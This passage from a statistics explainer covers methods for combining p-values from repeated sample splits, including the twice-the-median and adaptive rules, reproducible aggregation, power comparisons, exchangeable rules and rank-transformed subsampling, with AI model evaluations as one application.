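Since the choice of γ is somewhat arbitrary, Meinshausen and colleagues also propose an adaptive rule, which searches for the best γ and corrects for the search. Applying Rüger's rule to the eleven p-values with every k from 1 to 11 gives results from 0.040 to 0.41, and reporting only the smallest would be cheating. Hommel's rule corrects for this search with the factor 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11, which is about 3.0. That rule is also precise, so without the correction the search can have a size of 15 percent at the 0.05 level.

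The adaptive rule sets a lower limit γ_min, usually 0.05, and defines the combined p-value as

P = min{1, (1 − log γ_min) × the smallest Q(γ) for γ between γ_min and 1},

where log is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 0.05 the factor is 3.996. In the example, the smallest Q(γ) is 0.0403, so the adaptive p-value is about 0.16. The same eleven splits are significant at the 0.05 level under the fixed median and far from significant under the adaptive rule.

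The factor comes from a small change to the proof. For a fixed γ, each p-value contributes 1/γ if it is at most αγ and nothing otherwise, and the analyst rejects if the average contribution reaches 1. Under the null hypothesis the expected contribution is α. To allow for a search over γ, the proof gives each p-value p the largest contribution it could make for any permitted γ:

- 0 if p is at least α
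- α/p if p is between αγ_min and α
- 1/γ_min if p is below αγ_min

For a uniform p-value, the lowest range adds α to the expected contribution, and the middle range adds the integral of α/p, which is α × log(1/γ_min). The total is α(1 − log γ_min). By Markov's inequality, the error rate of the search is at most this total, so multiplying the search result by 1 − log γ_min keeps the rate at or below α. The search needs a lower limit on γ because log(1/γ_min) grows without bound as γ_min approaches zero.

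At the 0.05 level, the adaptive rule rejects if 5 percent of the splits have p-values of about 0.0006 or less, if 20 percent have 0.0025 or less, if half have 0.0063 or less, or if all have 0.0125 or less. Intermediate shares have intermediate thresholds. The fixed median rule rejects if half the splits have p-values of 0.025 or less. Which rule gives the smaller combined p-value depends on how the p-values are spread. If 20 of 100 splits give a p-value of 0.001 and the other 80 give 0.30, twice the median is 0.60 and the adaptive p-value is 0.02. If all 100 splits give 0.02, twice the median is 0.04 and the adaptive p-value is 0.08.

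Existing software may not use twice the median by default. R Documentation's *Calculate P-values Based on Multi-Splitting Approach* describes an implementation for regression in the statistical language R, and Lukas Meier, one of the method's inventors, is among its authors. By default, it runs 100 splits and uses the adaptive rule. It uses the fixed rule if the user supplies a single value of γ, and setting γ to 0.5 gives twice the median.

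### The experiments of 2009

Meinshausen and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on finding the few variables that matter among many. Each variable has its own null hypothesis, so they aimed to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the variables. On each split, they used one part of the data to select promising variables with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. They computed p-values for the selected variables on the other part and multiplied each by the number of variables selected. They then combined the results of 50 splits.

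They used three kinds of simulated data:

- 100 observations of 100 variables, with neighboring variables correlated at 0.5
- 100 observations of 1,000 variables with the same correlations
- 71 real measurements of the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes, with an artificial outcome

In each case, 5 or 10 variables truly affected the outcome and together explained between 20 and 94 percent of its variation. The single-split method exceeded the intended family-wise error rate of 5 percent in nearly all settings, sometimes by a wide margin. The multi-split method exceeded it in only a few and usually found slightly more of the true variables.

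Each setting had only 50 simulated datasets, so an estimate of a 5 percent error rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A small excess in any one setting could therefore be due to chance, but an excess in nearly every setting is less likely to be.

Meinshausen and colleagues also compared their method with the adaptive lasso, which selects variables without a significance test. Their simulation, with 100 observations of 200 variables, shows a drawback of strict error control. The table gives the average results when ten variables mattered equally.

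| Variation explained by the ten variables | Multi-split: true variables found | Multi-split: false variables | Adaptive lasso: true variables found | Adaptive lasso: false variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0 | 2.52 | 10.30 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 7.46 | 21.70 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 0 | 9.96 | 28.46 |
| 94% | 9.92 | 0.04 | 10.00 | 30.66 |

The multi-split method almost never reported a false variable, but it found most of the true ones only when they explained nearly all of the variation. Meinshausen and colleagues recommend it when false findings are expensive, such as when each one leads to a laboratory experiment.

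Only their method found a significant pattern in the DNA data, and they regard this result as substantial evidence of a true binding site. But nobody knew the correct answer for these data, so the example shows that the methods differ, not which was right.

None of these published results are for twice the median. In a preprint of the paper, Meinshausen and colleagues report that they tried it, as van de Wiel and colleagues had suggested, and found the results "not as convincing as for the adaptive choice". They give no figures, and the published version omits the comparison.

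They prefer the adaptive rule, probably because an unselected variable gets a p-value of 1 by convention. If the lasso misses a variable on more than half of the splits, its median p-value is 1, so the fixed rule cannot detect it however strong the evidence on the other splits, but the adaptive rule can. Classifier tests don't have this convention, so the preference may not carry over to them.

### Why the regression guarantee is asymptotic

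The proof by Markov's inequality holds for any number of items and splits, but it requires valid split-specific p-values. In regression, their validity depends on two assumptions about the selection step. The screening assumption is that the probability of selecting every variable that matters approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. The sparsity assumption is that the number of selected variables is less than half the number of observations, because otherwise least-squares regression on the testing half can't produce p-values.

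Screening matters because variables are often correlated. Suppose the lasso misses a gene that affects the outcome but selects a correlated gene that has no effect. On the testing part, the selected gene appears to have the missing gene's effect, so its p-value is too low. Repeating the split does not help if the lasso makes the same mistake each time.

Meinshausen and colleagues also state the guarantee for a finite sample. The probability that screening succeeds and the method makes a false rejection is at most α. The total error rate is therefore at most α plus the probability that screening fails on at least one split. They note that this probability typically shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, but its size is unknown for a particular dataset.

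The developer testing whether an update changed a language model doesn't need a screening assumption, because a poorly fitted classifier reduces power but doesn't produce false positives. If the items are independent, twice the median of the binomial p-values is a valid p-value for any number of items.

Many other evaluations use a t-test or a normal approximation, whose p-values are only approximately valid. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* extends the proof to this case. If the probability of a p-value at or below any given threshold is off by at most δ, the size of the combined test is at most α + 2δ, so the doubling also applies to the approximation error. Suppose each split has a 3.5 percent chance of a p-value of 0.025 or lower under the null hypothesis, when it should have a 2.5 percent chance. The combined test can then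 have a size of up to 7 percent at the 0.05 level, and additional splits do not lower that bound.

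## How many splits does a repeatable verdict need?

The twice-the-median rule is valid for any number of splits that the analyst fixes in advance. With one split, the rule doubles that split's p-value. The reason to draw more is to make the verdict repeatable, so that a colleague with the same items but different split seeds would reach it too. Eleven splits are sometimes enough, but even ten thousand may be too few when the evidence is close to the threshold.

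### The verdict as a majority of coin tosses

There are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to divide 400 items into two halves, and each gives a p-value. A split passes if its p-value is at most α/2, which is 0.025 at the 0.05 level, and π is the share of all possible splits that pass. The items, the answers and the procedure together determine π, although nobody can compute it exactly. Each of B randomly drawn splits passes independently with probability π, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. If B is odd, the rule rejects the null hypothesis when at least (B + 1)/2 splits pass.

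Six of the eleven invented p-values in the earlier example passed, or about 0.55. Suppose the true π is also 0.55. The chance that eleven new splits lead to a rejection is then the binomial probability of six or more passes, about 0.63. This chance rises to 0.84 with 101 splits and 0.999 with 1,001. If each analyst rejects with probability r, two analysts who draw their splits independently disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is 46 percent with 11 splits, 26 percent with 101 and 0.15 percent with 1,001.

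The same calculation for other values of π gives these chances of disagreement:

| Share of splits that pass (π) | 11 splits | 101 splits | 1,001 splits | 10,001 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 49% | 39% | 4% |
| 0.55 | 46% | 26% | 0.15% | under 0.01% |
| 0.60 | 37% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

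The figures are the same for shares equally far below one half, so 0.45 behaves like 0.55.

To reduce their chance of disagreeing to 5 percent, two analysts each need roughly 3.8 × π(1 − π)/(π − 0.5)² splits. That is about 90 splits if π is 0.60, 380 if it is 0.55, 9,500 if it is 0.51 and 950,000 if it is 0.501. At exactly 0.5, any odd number of splits gives a verdict no more repeatable than a coin toss. No practical number of splits settles such a case, so the analyst should report that the dataset lies on the boundary.

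Analysts can check whether their own verdict is likely to hold up with more splits. With 101 sorted p-values, the median over all possible splits lies between the 41st and the 61st with about 95 percent confidence. If the 61st is at most 0.025, using all possible splits would probably also lead to a rejection. For the eleven invented p-values, an interval with about 99 percent confidence runs from the second value, 0.008, to the tenth, 0.17. Doubling these limits shows that the combined p-value of 0.044 could have been anything from 0.016 to 0.34 with enough splits.

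An average over repeated splits can settle after far fewer splits than a verdict. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tests a method that produces sets of answers meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability. The researchers redrew the split 20 times in each of eight subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With a target of 95 percent, the sets included the correct answer 94.4 to 95.6 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation between splits of 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. An average over 20 such splits has a standard error below 0.4 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. In *Three routes to one answer*, Karim (2026) tracked the running median of treatment-effect estimates over up to 100 repetitions on one dataset. The median settled after 7 repetitions for one method and 12 for another, but varied more for others. Karim cautions that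 one dataset cannot show how many repetitions other analyses need.

### Drawing splits until the result is stable

Since π is unknown beforehand, it is hard to choose the number of splits in advance. Ritzwoller and Romano (2024), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, let the results determine it. Their user chooses a bound ξ on how far two analysts' results may differ, and an error rate β, the acceptable chance of exceeding that bound. The procedure then works as follows:

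1. Draw an initial set of at least 10 splits and compute the statistic, such as a p-value, on each.
2. Average the results so far, and estimate the variance of this average by dividing the sample variance of the results by their number.
3. Stop if the estimated variance is at most ½(ξ/z)², where z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5 percent. Otherwise, draw another split and return to step 2.

The factor of ½ is there because the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of either one.

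If two analysts follow this procedure on the same data, the probability that their averages differ by at least ξ approaches β as ξ shrinks. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data, so the items need not be independent. It also allows other randomness in the statistic, such as the random initialization of a neural network. However, a user's ξ may be too large for this approximation to be accurate. When ξ is large, the procedure can stop right after the initial splits, before it has a good estimate of the variance. In Ritzwoller and Romano's experiments, the actual error rate was close to β once the procedure used more than about 500 repetitions.

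They therefore recommend a pilot run of 20 or 30 splits. If v is the variance of the pilot p-values, the full run will need about 2v(z/ξ)² splits, and the user should choose a ξ for which this exceeds 500. For example, if the pilot p-values have a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound of ξ = 0.01 requires about 770 splits. A bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many, so ξ = 0.001 requires about 77,000.

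Ritzwoller and Romano used the procedure to stabilize p-values from three economic datasets and the choice of a regression model on a fourth. One dataset, from India, covers 890 trainees, some of whom had received information about prospective jobs through a program. A single analysis divided the trainees into five groups and used each in turn for testing. Its estimate of the effect on employment usually fell between 0.094 and 0.131, with a typical standard error of 0.054, so the choice of split could determine whether the effect was significant.

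| Analysis | Bound on the p-value | Average repetitions | Pairs of runs within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job information in India | 0.001 | 861 | 94.5% |
| Cash transfers in Kenya | 0.01 | 1,361 | 94.7% |
| Cash grants to farmers in Mali | 0.01 | 2,795 | 95.0% |

The target in the last column was 95 percent, so the guarantee held almost exactly. These numbers of repetitions are well above common practice. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* recommends 250 splits for the kind of test used on the Mali data. Ritzwoller and Romano found that even after averaging over 250 splits, the estimate varied between runs, with a gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles equal to 28 percent of its standard error.

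The procedure averages p-values, but Ritzwoller and Romano note that it also works for the median if the user estimates the variance with the bootstrap, resampling the recorded p-values with replacement many times and measuring how much the median varies across resamples. Since the rule doubles the median, two combined p-values are within 0.01 of each other only if their medians are within 0.005. If the median and the average lead to materially different results, Ritzwoller and Romano strongly encourage researchers to find out why some splits give extreme values.

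Two analysts' p-values can differ by less than the bound and still lead to different verdicts. With a bound of 0.01, one analyst may get 0.046 and another 0.053, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 level. The verdict is safe only if the combined p-value is further from the chosen level than the bound.

### How large could a second researcher's p-value be?

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* approaches the problem from the other direction. Ritzwoller and Romano's user specifies the repeatability and learns how many splits it takes. Here the researcher has already run a certain number of repetitions and calculates how repeatable the p-value is. For a one-sided test, the margin is

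δ = Φ(−t + zs) − Φ(−t),

where t is the researcher's test statistic and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The quantity s estimates how much the test statistics of two researchers would differ because of their splits alone, expressed as a standard deviation. The multiplier z is 1.645 for an error rate β of 5 percent. A second researcher's p-value will exceed the first by more than δ with a probability of about β.

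Suppose t is 2.0 and s is 0.2. The first researcher's p-value is then 0.023 and the margin is 0.025, so a second researcher has only about a 5 percent chance of getting a p-value above 0.047. The result looks repeatable at the 0.05 level. With a stricter β of 1 percent, the limit rises to 0.062, which leaves the verdict in doubt. Four times as many repetitions would halve s and lower the 1 percent limit to about 0.039.

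The measure applies to estimates averaged over many splits, with p-values from a large-sample normal approximation, but not to the doubled median. The paper suggests repeating the split at least about a tenth as many times as there are items, or 40 times for a dataset of 400. An analyst using the median rule can approximate a similar margin with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing two sets of B values from the recorded p-values and comparing their doubled medians.

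### When every split needs a new model

In most AI evaluations, the analyst can redraw the splits while reusing the language model's answers, which take a lot of computing to generate. The computing needed for repetition then depends on the fitting step. A linear model with 52 weights, like the one in LLM Dataset Inference, is fast enough to fit that 10,001 splits are practical. The poverty analysis in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* fits random forests across more than seven million splits of data on 319 households.

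Suppose instead that the analyst fine-tunes a neural classifier on every split, which takes ten minutes on one processor. Then 101 splits take 17 hours and 1,001 take a week. The work is easy to divide among many processors, but the total processor time stays the same. Dai and colleagues recommended 3 to 10 splits for large applications because of such computing times. Two analysts who each apply the median rule to five splits will disagree 27 percent of the time when π is 0.70 and 2 percent when it is 0.90. Five splits can therefore give a repeatable verdict only when π is close to 0 or 1.

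Ritzwoller and Romano show that for sufficiently stable fitting methods, using more folds per repetition barely changes the total number of splits needed. This total falls in proportion to the number of items, so a larger dataset needs fewer splits for the same bound. If the splits still take too much computation, they suggest considering a different fitting method. In the worked example, the developer could convert each answer to an embedding once and fit a small classifier to the embeddings on every split.

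Fitting a neural network or random forest also involves randomness, so two fits on the same split can give different p-values. The share π then averages over this randomness too, and the binomial calculation still holds if each fit uses a fresh random seed. The analyst has to record both the fitting seeds and the split seeds so that others can reproduce the result exactly.

### Trying seeds and adding splits

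Software usually generates all the split seeds from one starting number, the master seed. An analyst who dislikes the combined p-value can try another master seed and report the better result. Suppose π is 0.45, so that the splits as a whole do not support a rejection. With 11 splits per run, an analyst who tries ten master seeds has a 99 percent chance of at least one rejection. The chance is 82 percent with 101 splits per run and under 1 percent with 1,001.

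This selection can also push the false-positive rate above the chosen level. If the split-specific p-values are valid and the level is 0.05, a binomial calculation puts the maximum false-positive rate with 11 splits at about 3.3 percent for one master seed, 5.9 percent for the best of ten, and more than 15 percent for the best of a thousand. With 101 splits, the maximum for the best of ten is only about 5.1 percent. Ritzwoller and Romano acknowledge that their procedure can't prevent such searches either, but when the result is more stable, a search requires much more computation.

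Adding splits until the median falls below the threshold looks just as bad, yet it does not break the limit, provided that the analyst keeps every split. Ritzwoller and Romano prove this with a version of Markov's inequality for exchangeable sequences. A simpler argument works for freshly drawn splits. Suppose π is below 0.5, and the analyst checks after every split whether at least half have passed so far. The first split passes with probability π, and the analyst stops at once. Otherwise there is one more failure than there are passes, and the standard formula for a random walk puts the chance of ever making up the deficit at π/(1 − π). The total chance of a rejection is

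π + (1 − π) × π/(1 − π) = 2π.

If π is 0.5 or more, the chance is 1, which is at most 2π. When the null hypothesis is true, π averages at most α/2 over datasets, as in the proof of the median rule. The false-positive rate is therefore at most α, however long the analyst continues.

The verdict is less repeatable when the analyst can choose when to stop adding splits. With π at 0.45, an analyst who fixes the number of splits at 1,001 rejects less than 0.1 percent of the time, but one who keeps adding splits and stops at the first rejection will reject 90 percent of the time. With π at 0.25, the second analyst rejects half the time. Half of those rejections come on the first split, which brings back the p-value lottery at half the usual significance level. Restarting with a new master seed differs from continuing because it discards the unfavorable splits. With unlimited restarts, an analyst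 would eventually reject on any dataset where some splits pass.

The simplest remedy is to register the number of splits, the master seed and the fitting procedure before seeing any results. The analyst should also report how many splits passed, which shows how far the verdict depends on the registered seed. Another remedy is a combining rule that uses the exchangeability of the p-values to permit stopping. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also uses exchangeability to improve on rules for arbitrary dependence.

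An analyst can also register a two-stage plan, such as running 101 splits and continuing to 1,001 only if between 41 and 60 of the first 101 pass. This plan keeps the false-positive rate at or below α because it rejects only when at least half of the splits so far have passed. If π is 0.70, it stops after 101 splits about 98 percent of the time. If π is 0.55, it usually needs all 1,001, but two analysts who follow it will disagree less than 1 percent of the time.

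## How much power does the rule cost, and do other methods lose less?

The twice-the-median rule loses power because it has to control false positives even under the worst possible dependence between splits. The loss depends on the size of the effect and on how closely the results of different splits agree.

### A model of correlated splits

Guo and Shah use a simple model to study this loss. Each split gives a test statistic T, and large values count against the null hypothesis. T is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and any two splits of a dataset have correlation ρ. Under the null hypothesis μ is 0. If the statistics are jointly normal, the result of split i is

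Tᵢ = μ + √ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Z₀ is the luck of the dataset, which all the splits share, and Zᵢ is the luck of one split. Drawing more splits averages out the second kind of luck but leaves the first untouched.

This example applies the median rule to the model, assuming a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a correlation of 0.5, and enough splits that the random variation between them averages out. A correlation of 0.5 is a natural starting point because Kravitz, Carroll and Ruppert (2019), in *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations*, find exactly this value for the means of two random halves of a dataset, which share half of their items on average. The value applies to a classifier test if every fit produces the same classifier, but the correlation tends to be lower if the fits differ.

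With very many splits, the median statistic is μ + √ρ × Z₀. Twice the median p-value is at most 0.05 when this statistic is at least 1.96, whereas the statistic from a single split only has to reach 1.645. The power is therefore Φ((μ − 1.96)/√ρ) for the median rule and Φ(μ − 1.645) for a single split, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Test | Size | Power at μ = 1.5 | Power at μ = 2.5 | Power at μ = 3 |
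|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 0.050 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Twice the median | 0.003 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Median without doubling | 0.010 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Average statistic, correlation known | 0.050 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

For a classifier tested on 200 items, the three values of μ correspond to accuracies of about 55, 59 and 61 percent. At 55 percent, the median rule misses many effects that a single split would detect. At 61 percent, it does slightly better than a single split. The two tests have equal power, 86 percent, when μ is about 2.7.

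If the classifier's accuracy stays the same as the dataset grows, the median rule needs 42 percent more items than a single split to reach 50 percent power, 6 percent more to reach 80 percent, and 4 percent fewer to reach 90 percent. An analyst who plans for high power therefore gets a repeatable verdict with few or no extra items, but the rule loses a lot of power when the dataset is small and the effect is weak.

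A lower correlation ρ raises the median rule's power when μ is above 1.96 and lowers it when μ is below. At μ = 2.5, the power is 0.89 if ρ is 0.2 and 0.73 if ρ is 0.8. At μ = 1.5, the corresponding figures are 0.15 and 0.30. When the correlation is low, most of the luck averages out, so the median statistic stays close to μ.

The last row of the table shows how much information the splits contain, based on Guo and Shah's formula for a test that averages the statistics and treats their correlation as known. This test has a size of exactly 5 percent and more power than both the single split and the median rule at every effect size. Most of the median rule's loss therefore comes from its strict threshold, which isn't adjusted for how much the averaging reduces the noise.

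### When many splits do worse than one

DiCiccio (2018), in *Hypothesis testing using multiple data splitting*, developed ways to combine splits, hoping to recover the power lost by testing on only part of the data. But DiCiccio, DiCiccio and Romano (2020), in *Exact tests via multiple data splitting*, showed that combining many splits can give less power than using one. Guo and Shah found further examples in simulations of their own applications, where they tried rules including twice the average p-value and Bonferroni, but not twice the median.

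Lecture slides from ETH Zurich, by contrast, call multiple splitting "much more reliable and statistically better than splitting once". The slides concern regression with many variables, where correcting for multiple tests usually makes the significance levels much stricter, and doubling a p-value matters less at a strict level. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5 and a level of 0.0001, the median rule overtakes a single split at 72 percent power instead of 86 percent. Regression users also tend to apply the adaptive rule, which can detect a variable even if most splits fail to select it. The two views are compatible, and the developer's classifier test, with one null hypothesis and a level of 0.05, is closer to the case that is unfavorable to multiple splitting.

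The adaptive rule can be extremely conservative for a single hypothesis. Kravitz and colleagues ran it on 100,000 simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis was true, and it rejected 12 times. A test that used its full 5 percent error allowance would have rejected about 5,000 times. This result does not apply directly to twice the median, which would reject about 280 times in 100,000 under the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5.

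### Could the analyst simply estimate the correlation?

In the Gaussian model, the variance of the statistics across splits of one dataset is 1 − ρ, so an analyst could estimate ρ from the observed spread. The eleven invented p-values from the earlier example, converted to normal statistics, have a mean of 1.79 and a variance of 0.50, which suggests that ρ is 0.50. With that correlation, the average of eleven such statistics has a standard deviation of 0.74 under the null hypothesis. The observed average is 2.4 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.008, compared with 0.044 from doubling the median.

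The calculation assumes that the statistics from different splits are jointly normal, and Guo and Shah give a simple case where they are not. An analyst tests whether three measurements all have a mean of zero. The analyst uses one half of the data to choose a direction, the vector of sample means, and the other half to test whether the measurements have a positive mean in that direction. Each split's statistic is close to normal in large samples, but the average over 200 splits is clearly not normal, however large the dataset. A developer's classifier test has the same structure, because the classifier is also a direction learned from one part of the data and tested on the other.

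Guo and Shah prove that when an averaged test statistic is compared with the normal distribution without correction, the false positive rate can reach 2α. They also prove that halving the average first makes the test valid at the usual significance levels. This correction is far stricter than doubling the median p-value. In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, halving the average gives a power of only 0.34 at μ = 3, compared with 0.93 for doubling the median.

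### Simulating the null hypothesis

An analyst who can generate data under the null hypothesis has no need for a worst-case factor. Kravitz and colleagues do this in regression problems where a score is estimated on one part of the data and tested on the other:

1. Split the data many times, typically 50, and average the p-values.
2. Generate many artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis is true.
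3. Repeat the whole splitting procedure on each artificial dataset and record its average p-value.
4. Report the share of artificial averages that are smaller than the real one.

If the distribution of the random errors is known, the test is exact apart from simulation error. Otherwise the analyst can resample the residuals, which makes the test approximate. With a known error distribution, 100 observations and 50 splits, its power was within 1.5 percentage points of the F-test's. The F-test is the standard full-data test for this problem and the most powerful of its kind.

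The developer with 400 questions has an even better option, because relabeling the answers with new coin tosses simulates the null hypothesis exactly. The developer can do this 999 times, run all 101 splits on each relabeled dataset, and record the median p-value each time. If c of these medians are no larger than the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,000. This p-value is valid for any number of items and any dependence between splits, and it doesn't need doubling. In the Gaussian model with very many splits, the test would have the power shown in the last row of the table. It takes 101,000 fits, which would take about 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per fit and almost two years at ten minutes per fit.

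For evaluations of this kind, simulation is a better choice than twice the median whenever the fitting is fast. But simulation requires a known way to generate data under the null hypothesis, and many evaluations don't have one. For example, nobody can rerun the process that determined which texts a company used for training.

### Why a better rule has to use the order of the splits

The p-values from repeated splits are exchangeable. Gasparin and colleagues proved that a symmetric rule, one that ignores the order of the p-values, cannot benefit from this. Randomly shuffling any set of p-values makes them exchangeable, so a rule that is valid for exchangeable p-values is valid for the shuffled ones. A symmetric rule gives the same result before and after the shuffle, so it is also valid for the original p-values, whatever their dependence.

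Other symmetric rules have their own worst-case factors and may do better or worse than the median on a given set of p-values. On the eleven invented p-values, twice the median gives 0.044. Twice the average gives 0.15, because the two or three largest values raise the average. Multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72) gives 0.083. Bonferroni happens to give 0.044 as well, but its factor grows with the number of splits.

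Gasparin and colleagues' improved rule uses the order in which the analyst drew the splits. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. After each new split, take the lower median of all the p-values so far and double it.
2. Keep the smallest result seen up to that point.
3. Reject the null hypothesis if this smallest result is at most α.

Taking a minimum over many looks at the data doesn't inflate the error rate here, as it normally would, because the version of Markov's inequality for exchangeable sequences bounds the probability that the running average ever reaches a threshold. For the same reason, an analyst can keep adding splits. The rule requires only that the p-values be valid and exchangeable under the null hypothesis, and it holds for any number of items. If the p-values are only approximately valid, so is the result.

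The rule also lets analysts stop adding splits at any time. A version for a fixed number of splits K uses the same slightly smaller factor as Rüger's rule, which is 11/6 for the median of eleven p-values.

Gasparin and colleagues illustrate the gain with three p-values that are independent 90 percent of the time and identical otherwise, under an alternative that makes small p-values common. In this example, a single p-value tested at the 0.05 level has a power of 0.55. The ordinary median rule, which uses a factor of 3/2 for three p-values, has a lower power of 0.51, while the exchangeable rule has a higher power of 0.62.

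The same ranking holds in the Gaussian model. In a worked example with ρ = 0.5 and unlimited splits, the exchangeable rule has a size of 0.049 and a power of 0.54, 0.91 and 0.98 at μ = 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Its power is higher than that of a single split at all three effect sizes.

### Part of the lottery returns

The extra power makes the result less repeatable, because it now depends on which splits come first. If we apply the fixed version to the eleven p-values in ascending order, the first value alone gives 11/6 × 0.004, or about 0.007. Later splits cannot raise this result, because the rule keeps the smallest one. In descending order, the running median reaches its lowest value, 0.022, only at the last split. The result is then 0.040, the same as under Rüger's rule, which ignores order.

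These two orders show only the possible range. An analyst cannot validly sort the p-values before applying the rule, because sorting would destroy the exchangeability it relies on. In practice the order is random, and for these eleven values every order leads to a rejection at the 0.05 level. At the 0.02 level, one order in five does.

The rule formalizes adding splits until the result is significant. It controls the false-positive rate but makes the verdict less repeatable. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, two analysts who each use unlimited splits under this rule disagree about 23 percent of the time. They disagree 33 percent of the time if each uses a single split, and almost never if each uses the ordinary median rule with very many splits. More splits cannot remove the disagreement under this rule, because an early run of low p-values counts permanently.

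Gasparin and colleagues also describe a randomized rule that does not need exchangeability. For the eleven p-values, it picks one of the six smallest at random and multiplies it by 11/6, so the result again lies between 0.007 and 0.040. They warn that a researcher could rerun such a rule until it gives the result they want. An analyst who can choose a new master seed could do the same with the exchangeable rule.

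They recommend the exchangeable median rule when the p-values are strongly dependent, and an exchangeable version of Hommel's rule when the analyst has no idea how strong the dependence is. In simulations with 100 p-values, the ranking of the methods at a correlation of 0.81 was almost the reverse of the ranking at 0.01. The ordinary median is a better choice than either rule for an analyst who splits repeatedly mainly to make the verdict repeatable, even though it has less power.

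### Estimating the dependence from small subsamples

Guo and Shah designed rank-transformed subsampling to keep both power and repeatability. Instead of assuming the worst about the dependence between splits, it estimates the dependence by repeating the whole analysis on small subsamples of the data. For a dataset of n items and L splits, the steps are:

1. Compute the test statistic on L random splits of the full dataset and combine them, for example by averaging.
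2. Shuffle the items and cut them into separate subsamples of about n/log n items each, where log is the natural logarithm. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
3. On every subsample, carry out L random splits and record all the statistics in a table with one row per subsample.
4. Rank all the entries in the table together, and replace each one with the value that the null distribution of a single split would have at that rank.
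5. Combine each row in the same way as the real statistics. The p-value is the share of rows whose combined value exceeds the real one.

The fourth step deals with a problem in ordinary subsampling. If the null hypothesis is false, the subsamples also contain the effect, so the real result looks less unusual beside them. The ranking makes the individual entries follow the null distribution but preserves the dependence within each row. Without the ranking, about a quarter of the bias would remain even with ten million items, by the rate in Guo and Shah's theory.

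The method assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution, that a single split's statistic has a known continuous null distribution in large samples, and that the combined statistic converges to some distribution as the dataset grows. That limiting distribution need not be normal or known. Under these conditions, the test's size approaches the chosen level as the dataset grows, but this is not guaranteed for a fixed number of items.

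In the three-measurement problem with 200 splits and equal halves, the method's power stayed close to that of an ideal test based on the true null distribution. Two runs of the method on the same data disagreed less than 5 percent of the time, compared with up to 30 percent for two single splits. Guo and Shah also used it on gene activity in 111 kidney tumors of three known subtypes, to test whether a group of tumors forms more than one cluster. With 6,000 splits, the p-values were stable and clearly separated the subtypes, while using one split made two of the subtypes harder to tell apart.

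Rank-transformed subsampling needs many extra fits. With 400 items, 101 splits and 100 shuffles, there are 600 subsamples of 66 items each, so the method needs 60,600 fits on top of the original 101. These fits are small and easy to run in parallel. A more serious problem is that a test on 33 items, half of a subsample, can produce only a few different p-values when each item scores 0 or 1. This makes the assumption of a continuous distribution doubtful, so the developer would do better to simulate the null hypothesis with new coin tosses. Rank-transformed subsampling is more attractive when the dataset is large, the scores are continuous and there is no way to simulate the null hypothesis.

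The method estimates and uses the joint distribution of the p-values, so Gasparin and colleagues expect it to have more power than their own rule when the method's assumptions hold. Their rule doesn't need the original data and takes almost no computation.

### Cross-fitting and a central limit theorem

Cross-fitting, which the CLEAR test applied to two halves of the data, also works with more parts, called folds. The analyst fits on all but one fold, tests on the remaining one, repeats this until every fold has been used for testing, and averages the results. With five folds, each fit uses 80 percent of the items instead of half.

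The usual standard error treats the results from different folds as uncorrelated, which can make it too small. If the correlation between the results of L folds is ρ, the true variance is 1 + ρ(L − 1) times the assumed one. Guo and Shah simulated estimating an effect after using random forests to remove the influence of background variables. With 500 observations and two folds, the true variance was 46 percent larger than assumed. Nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 86 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent with 2,000 observations. Intervals from rank-transformed subsampling contained it 94 and 96 percent of the time, respectively, but at 500 observations they were 40 percent wider than the usual ones.

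*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* proves a theorem about repeated cross-fitting, in which the analyst redraws the folds many times and averages all the estimates. The average is approximately normal in large samples if the items are independent draws from one distribution, a standard moment condition holds, and the fitted model converges to some limit as the dataset grows. The limit can be any model, even a bad one, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so the theorem applies to complex methods such as random forests and neural networks.

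The estimate describes the fitted models rather than an ideal one. With squared error, it is the average expected error of those models. A model that averages their predictions has an expected error no larger than this, so the analyst can use it afterwards. In applications to poverty prediction and charitable giving, repeated cross-fitting had more power than existing alternatives, and the gain was often large enough to make an otherwise insignificant result significant.

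Normal intervals based on the theorem can still be too narrow in some important cases, such as when comparing the performance of two models, a common task in AI evaluation, or when the fitted model approaches a constant. The developer's classifier may be an example of the second case, because under the null hypothesis it has nothing to learn and its predicted probabilities may all approach one half. The ordinary normal formula doesn't guarantee a correct false-positive rate in either case. The paper develops a separate method for comparing two models that accounts for the dependence across splits.

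### Median-combined intervals

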